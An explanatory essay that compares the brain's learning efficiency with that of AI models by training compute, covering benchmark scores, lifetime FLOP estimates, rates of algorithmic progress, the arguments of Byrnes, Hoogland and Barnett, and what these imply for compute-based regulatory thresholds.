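Models have much broader knowledge than any one person. MMLU, a standard test, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. People without specialist training got about 35% right, while GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. Models' knowledge has since become deeper too. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem people had failed to solve despite a large prize. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

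But people can keep learning from experience, which these models mostly can't. A new employee is much more useful after six months because of what they have learned on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. It can use the text in its context, including notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't build up skill as the employee does. Byrnes's test in 2025 was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Some people have done this, and he thought existing AIs were nowhere near it.

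A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. This is an unfair comparison of learning methods, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how the world works. Byrnes accepts that and proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. He argues that if any known program could then drive as well as a person, somebody would have done it, since it would be far easier than what the self-driving companies do. The network in a car also has to be small, which may explain part of the difference, but a company could run this test in a data center.

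Even with the same amount of practice, how programs compare with people varies widely between games. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 games and averaged 2.4 times the human score. In *Private Eye*, which requires a lot of exploration before any reward, it scored 100, while the human reference was about 70,000. The average makes the program look better than people, but it doesn't show what the program would need to match them at *Private Eye*.

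The result also depends on which ability is used to match people with models. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next word of a text, and people can't reach the models' level on that task however long they spend learning. Next-word prediction would be an odd ability to choose for the comparison, though.

Small mismatches in ability can matter a great deal, because the last improvements are expensive. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects that, around the level of top human experts, ten times the compute will raise an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. (One standard deviation is the distance from an average performer to one who beats 84% of the others.) On that guess, a model one standard deviation below the person needs this much more compute to draw level:

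10^(1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 7 times

If ability rises by 1.2 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, a mismatch of two standard deviations corresponds to a factor of about 46 in compute. A 100-fold gap could then really be about 2-fold or nearly 5,000-fold, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The rate of 1.2 is one commenter's guess. The same commenter estimates a rate of 2 to 4 for the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and at that rate the same mismatch would change the gap less.

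### One lifetime or a hundred

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and can do the desk work of a hundred professions about as well as an ordinary practitioner. If one human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, training the model takes 100 times as much compute as one practitioner's lifetime, but the same amount as the lifetimes of a hundred practitioners, one from each profession. By the second comparison, the brain has no efficiency advantage.

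A hundred full lifetimes is too many, because lawyers and chemists all learned to talk, read and count before they specialised. It makes more sense to count the first 18 years once and the next 14 years separately for each profession:

18 + 100 × 14 = 1,418 years, or about 44 lifetimes

The gap is then about 2.3. If five years of training is enough for each profession, the total falls to 518 years, or 16 lifetimes, and the gap rises to about 6.

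It still makes sense to count only one lifetime, because a developer who wanted only a lawyer couldn't train one for a hundredth of the compute. The model would still need language, common sense and a lot of general knowledge. Perhaps the lawyer alone would take half the compute of the full model. The gap for a lawyer would then be a factor of 50, and the other 99 professions together would take only the other half of the compute. A person can't learn all 100 professions, because people have to study one thing at a time and have only so many years. That limitation is due to lifespan as much as to how people learn.

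To compare learning efficiency, we should compare the least compute a brain and an AI model each need to learn the same set of abilities. Nobody has measured this for a single profession, and companies have little reason to, because they can sell the breadth of a model's abilities. This reasoning therefore can't narrow the range much further than 2 to 100, even before accounting for uncertainty in the brain estimate.

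Selection raises a similar problem for top performance. A reader of a 2022 post by Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one training run of DeepMind's MuZero produces a champion at Go every time, while most people who try to become champions fail. East Asian Go schools have put tens of thousands of children through full-time study to get a few. Take just 10,000 students and three years each, at 10^15 FLOP/s:

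10^4 × 9.5 × 10^7 s × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^27 FLOP

That is a thousand lifetimes for a handful of champions, who retire and need replacing. This is a fair way to count what it takes to produce a champion, but it is weak evidence of how efficiently the champion learned. All 10,000 students also learned plenty of other things in those three years.

### What else the ratio contains

Even if the abilities were perfectly matched, the ratio would reflect the learner's starting point as well as its learning method. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and monsters were unrecognizable. When they hid the main visual cues about objects together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. A learning program they tested on a related game was hardly affected by the loss of most such cues, because it had never used them. The players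 had the same brains in both versions, so the tenfold difference came from what they already knew or were born expecting.

A lifetime compute total includes the learning done in childhood but not the head start from evolution. This omission matters to someone who wants to know whether gradient descent is a bad learning rule, though it may not matter to an engineer who only wants to know what is possible.

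The ratio also depends on how much compute developers choose to use for training. If a developer doubles the compute for a training run, the ratio doubles and the model usually gets somewhat better, even though the learning method is the same. A curve of ability against compute describes efficiency better, but each total gives only one point on such a curve. Estimating the brain's advantage from these two points requires knowing how little training compute a model could use and still match a person.

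Matching the brain and the model for breadth of learning shrinks the brain's apparent advantage, but accounting for the abilities that models still lack enlarges it, perhaps without limit. A small ratio could mean that the brain learns most things no better than a model does, or that it uses a much better method and today's models compensate by training on far more text than anyone could read.

### What one lifetime of compute can buy

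A more direct test of learning efficiency is to hold compute near 10^24 FLOP and see what the resulting models can do. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B each used slightly less than that. Training FLOP is calculated as six times the active parameters times the tokens, except for GPT-4. The scores are the developers' own, and those for the three open models are for the pretrained versions. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems.

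| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Lifetimes | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 86% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 0.8 | 69% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 7 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 81% | 92% |

The error rate on arithmetic problems for a model trained with less than one lifetime of compute fell from 43% to 8% in less than two years. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched GPT-4 on these problems with a thirtieth of the compute, but scored lower on MMLU. DeepSeek-V3 came close to GPT-4 on both tests with less than a sixth of the compute.

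Efficiency at human-lifetime compute has therefore risen, at least for exam questions. It is less clear how much of the rise is due to better learning. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text, and the total excludes the compute used for those models. Developers also had two more years to collect text that resembles the questions. Neither test involves working for months at an unfamiliar job, where people still have the clearest advantage.

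For 2026, the evidence at this budget is less direct. If methods kept improving threefold a year after April 2025, a run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP using the April 2025 methods. This is an extrapolation, not a test result. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models needed less than 10^26 FLOP, but that limit is more than a hundred times this budget.

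### Gains that appear only at large scale

The threefold rate is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold improvement each year, which means halving every 6 months. A study of open models found about a threefold improvement each year, which means halving every 7½ months.

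The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives a much faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The estimate includes improvements after pretraining, which the older figure of three mostly leaves out.

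However, a follower can catch up with less compute by distilling a stronger model, and the method counts that saving as algorithmic progress. The figure is therefore a good guide to how quickly followers can reach last year's frontier, but a weaker one to how much compute the first system with some new ability would need.

There is also some doubt about what the older estimates measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a reported 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations of the period from small models, one at a time. Together these innovations explained a gain of less than 10-fold. Others from the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, while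 a 100-fold gain averages only about 1.5-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the research group MIT FutureTech, such innovations account for most of the past decade's gains in pretraining. Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepts this point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

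This matters for comparisons with the brain because the brain's compute budget is fixed. If a new method made runs of 10^26 FLOP ten times as efficient but barely helped at 10^24, reported progress would look excellent, but the best model that one human lifetime of compute can produce would hardly have changed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a way to separate the efficiency gain at constant compute from the extra gain that comes with larger scale. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25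 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. That seems right for his question of how fast companies can improve. But the step from 10^26 down to 10^24 FLOP is far larger than the threefold step in his example, so more of the gain could be lost. Still, 10^24 FLOP is far above 10^16, where the experiments' fits begin, and the table of models above suggests that much recent progress does carry over to human-lifetime budgets.

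### Hoogland and Barnett

Hoogland's 2022 post argued that brains aren't that much more efficient than computers, though most of his evidence was about energy. He put the Fugaku supercomputer at 450 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, and used Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. By those figures, Fugaku uses about 3,300 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Hoogland then argued that people waste most of the sunlight that goes into their food, while solar panels waste much less, and that correcting for this makes the brain and Fugaku about equally efficient. Readers objected that the inefficiency of plants and guts shouldn't count against the brain. The correction matters less for an H100, which at its peak uses only 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

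For training, he compared GPT-3 with the evolution of bees and found evolution worse by at least 15 orders of magnitude. Byrnes replied that the right comparison was with learning during a lifetime. GPT-3 had used about a third of a human lifetime's compute but was much less capable than a person, so the better comparison favoured the brain at that time.

Hoogland's conclusion still has some support. When a reader said that AI clearly needs more examples than people do, he answered that people had probably had a larger training set, much of it in their evolutionary past. Models have also improved enormously since 2022 without any sign of a method like the brain's. If models get full credit for breadth, a gap of 2 to 6 is defensible, and the brain could fairly be called "not much more efficient", except at continual learning. Hoogland also noted that brains are vastly more efficient than computers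 if the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with the human total of about 10^24 FLOP, which cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. He says the cost could fall below that of the brain's compute, because evolution did not optimize for intelligence that is cheap to manufacture in a modern economy.

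One reader objected that this assumes training algorithms as good as human learning. Barnett answered that the word "eventually" makes this assumption easy to meet, and that the genome is too small to hold much pretraining from evolution. The point about the genome is sound, but a program short enough to fit in a genome can still be very hard to find.

### One consumer graphics card

Byrnes expects the requirement to be much lower still. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a future kind of AI will do what people do, "starting from random initialization", with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. He thinks language models will never do this, but that a new method closer to the one in the brain's cortex will. He ignores today's curves of performance against compute partly because LSTMs and transformers already have different ones.

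The hardware he has in mind is a gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 4090. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, also by Byrnes, gives its speed as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Dividing the total by the speed shows how long training would take:

10^22 FLOP ÷ (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.2 × 10^8 s, or 3.8 years

The table repeats this calculation for other totals. The last two columns use a third of peak speed, which is more realistic, and the last one uses ten H100 chips instead of the card.

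| Training total (FLOP) | One card, full speed | One card, a third of full speed | Ten H100s, a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4.6 months | 14 months | 3.5 days |
| 10^22 | 3.8 years | 11 years | 5 weeks |
| 10^23 | 38 years | 115 years | 11 months |
| 10^24 | 380 years | 1,150 years | 9.5 years |

The card can run about twice as fast if the program uses its special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which would halve the times in the first two columns. Even then, one card would take too long to do a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the usual human total. With Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, 10^14 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^23 FLOP, and the card needs roughly as long as a person takes to grow up. The times match because a chip that is just fast enough to run a brain in real time takes as long as a childhood to simulate one.

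Byrnes says that training on one card might take "many months". That would require a total of around 10^21 FLOP, well below his own figure of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He reaches the lower total by counting 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second, allowing one FLOP for each, and then dividing by about 100 because the algorithm would be written directly instead of by simulating neurons. This leaves 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, or 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP for a lifetime, which the card could do in two weeks to five months. But he says that he gives no justification for the factor of 100, and the difference between months and decades depends entirely on it.

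Byrnes is more confident about running such a system than about training it. He gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, one 2023 gaming PC could run an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gets from running to training by making a comparison with people. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute of that engineer's next year of work, while an estimate for language models put the equivalent ratio at several hundred million. He doesn't claim to know why the ratios differ so much.

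Memory could be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on the card. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. He also came to think that learning needs much more storage than the finished knowledge does, because a learner has to keep track of many possible ideas about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong. He kept his headline estimate, but memory seems to be a problem for training on one card even if the finished system could run on it. Jacob Cannell, whose ranking of brains and machines assumed a higher human total, told him that training would take around a thousand graphics chips because of memory rather than speed.

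The 2026 essay on the sample efficiency gap argues that training will probably take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than the best consumer card can supply. Running the 4090 at full speed for a year gives 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so a thousand times more is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only two or three human lifetimes of learning compute, and about a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The estimate therefore strongly contradicts Byrnes's view on gaming cards, but it is compatible with training coming to need much less compute than it does now.

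In most of the essay's examples, learning from less data takes more compute. Programs that plan with a learned model of the world train on events that the model generates, and language models rewrite their training text in new forms. The essay also describes an exception, in which researchers trained a language model on patterns from simple grid simulations before it saw any text, and it then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. So data and compute can be saved together, although nobody has yet done so by anything close to a factor of a thousand.

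This reply doesn't address Byrnes's main reason, his estimate of what the brain computes. The two sides disagree about whether 10^14 FLOP/s or less is enough to run the brain's learning method on a chip, and about whether anyone will find that method. Byrnes's upper limit is within the plausible range. But there is no working example of the method, so a compute figure for it deserves much less confidence than one for methods in use.

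The commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method might come but doubts that its first versions would need little compute. They would be inefficient, perhaps a thousand times worse than the brain, and would first work on the largest clusters. Developers might also combine them with language models. On this view, somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had already responded in his earlier essay that far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones, so a university group or start-up could easily find the method first. Either outcome is possible, but early versions of machine learning methods are normally inefficient, and the transformer had to be scaled up for years before it could do most of what made it famous.

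### What it means for compute limits

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the usual estimate of the brain's compute, these thresholds equal the compute of 10 and 100 human lifetimes.

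If companies can reach the brain's efficiency, somebody could train a system as able as an educated adult without coming near any of these thresholds. A thousand H100s running at a third of their peak speed would do the required 10^24 FLOP in five weeks. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but Llama 2 already used almost 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and a threshold low enough to cover the new system would also cover many harmless ones. Lawmakers would need to rely more on tests of what a model can do, which are difficult to apply to models that developers haven't disclosed.

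Byrnes and Barnett both take this possibility seriously but draw different lessons. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, so monitoring giant data centers would help only a little. Regulating the small experiments that might lead to the method also seems hopeless to him. Barnett is more worried about what governments would do to keep control. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a long ban on advanced AI would have to become steadily more intrusive, and he thinks keeping one in place for more than a few decades might require a global police state. He did not think the evidence he had in 2023 justified that. His argument depends only on 10^24 FLOP eventually being enough, while Byrnes's depends on a far lower total.

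If AI training does not reach brain-like efficiency, the most capable models will still require large clusters, which governments can find and monitor. Fixed compute thresholds would still become outdated as algorithms improve, and Anthropic has already released frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

That disclosure led backslashN to question Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development by international agreement. Under Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Its reasoning is that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If less compute is enough, publishing also helps people whom nobody is monitoring. Another forum user concluded that secret projects must be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He still estimates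 that matching Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP.

Limits on training also don't restrict models that already exist. Byrnes points out that even if only a few closely watched companies could train a powerful system from scratch, its weights would probably leak sooner or later. Adapting a leaked model to a new purpose takes far less compute than training one, so many people could do it.
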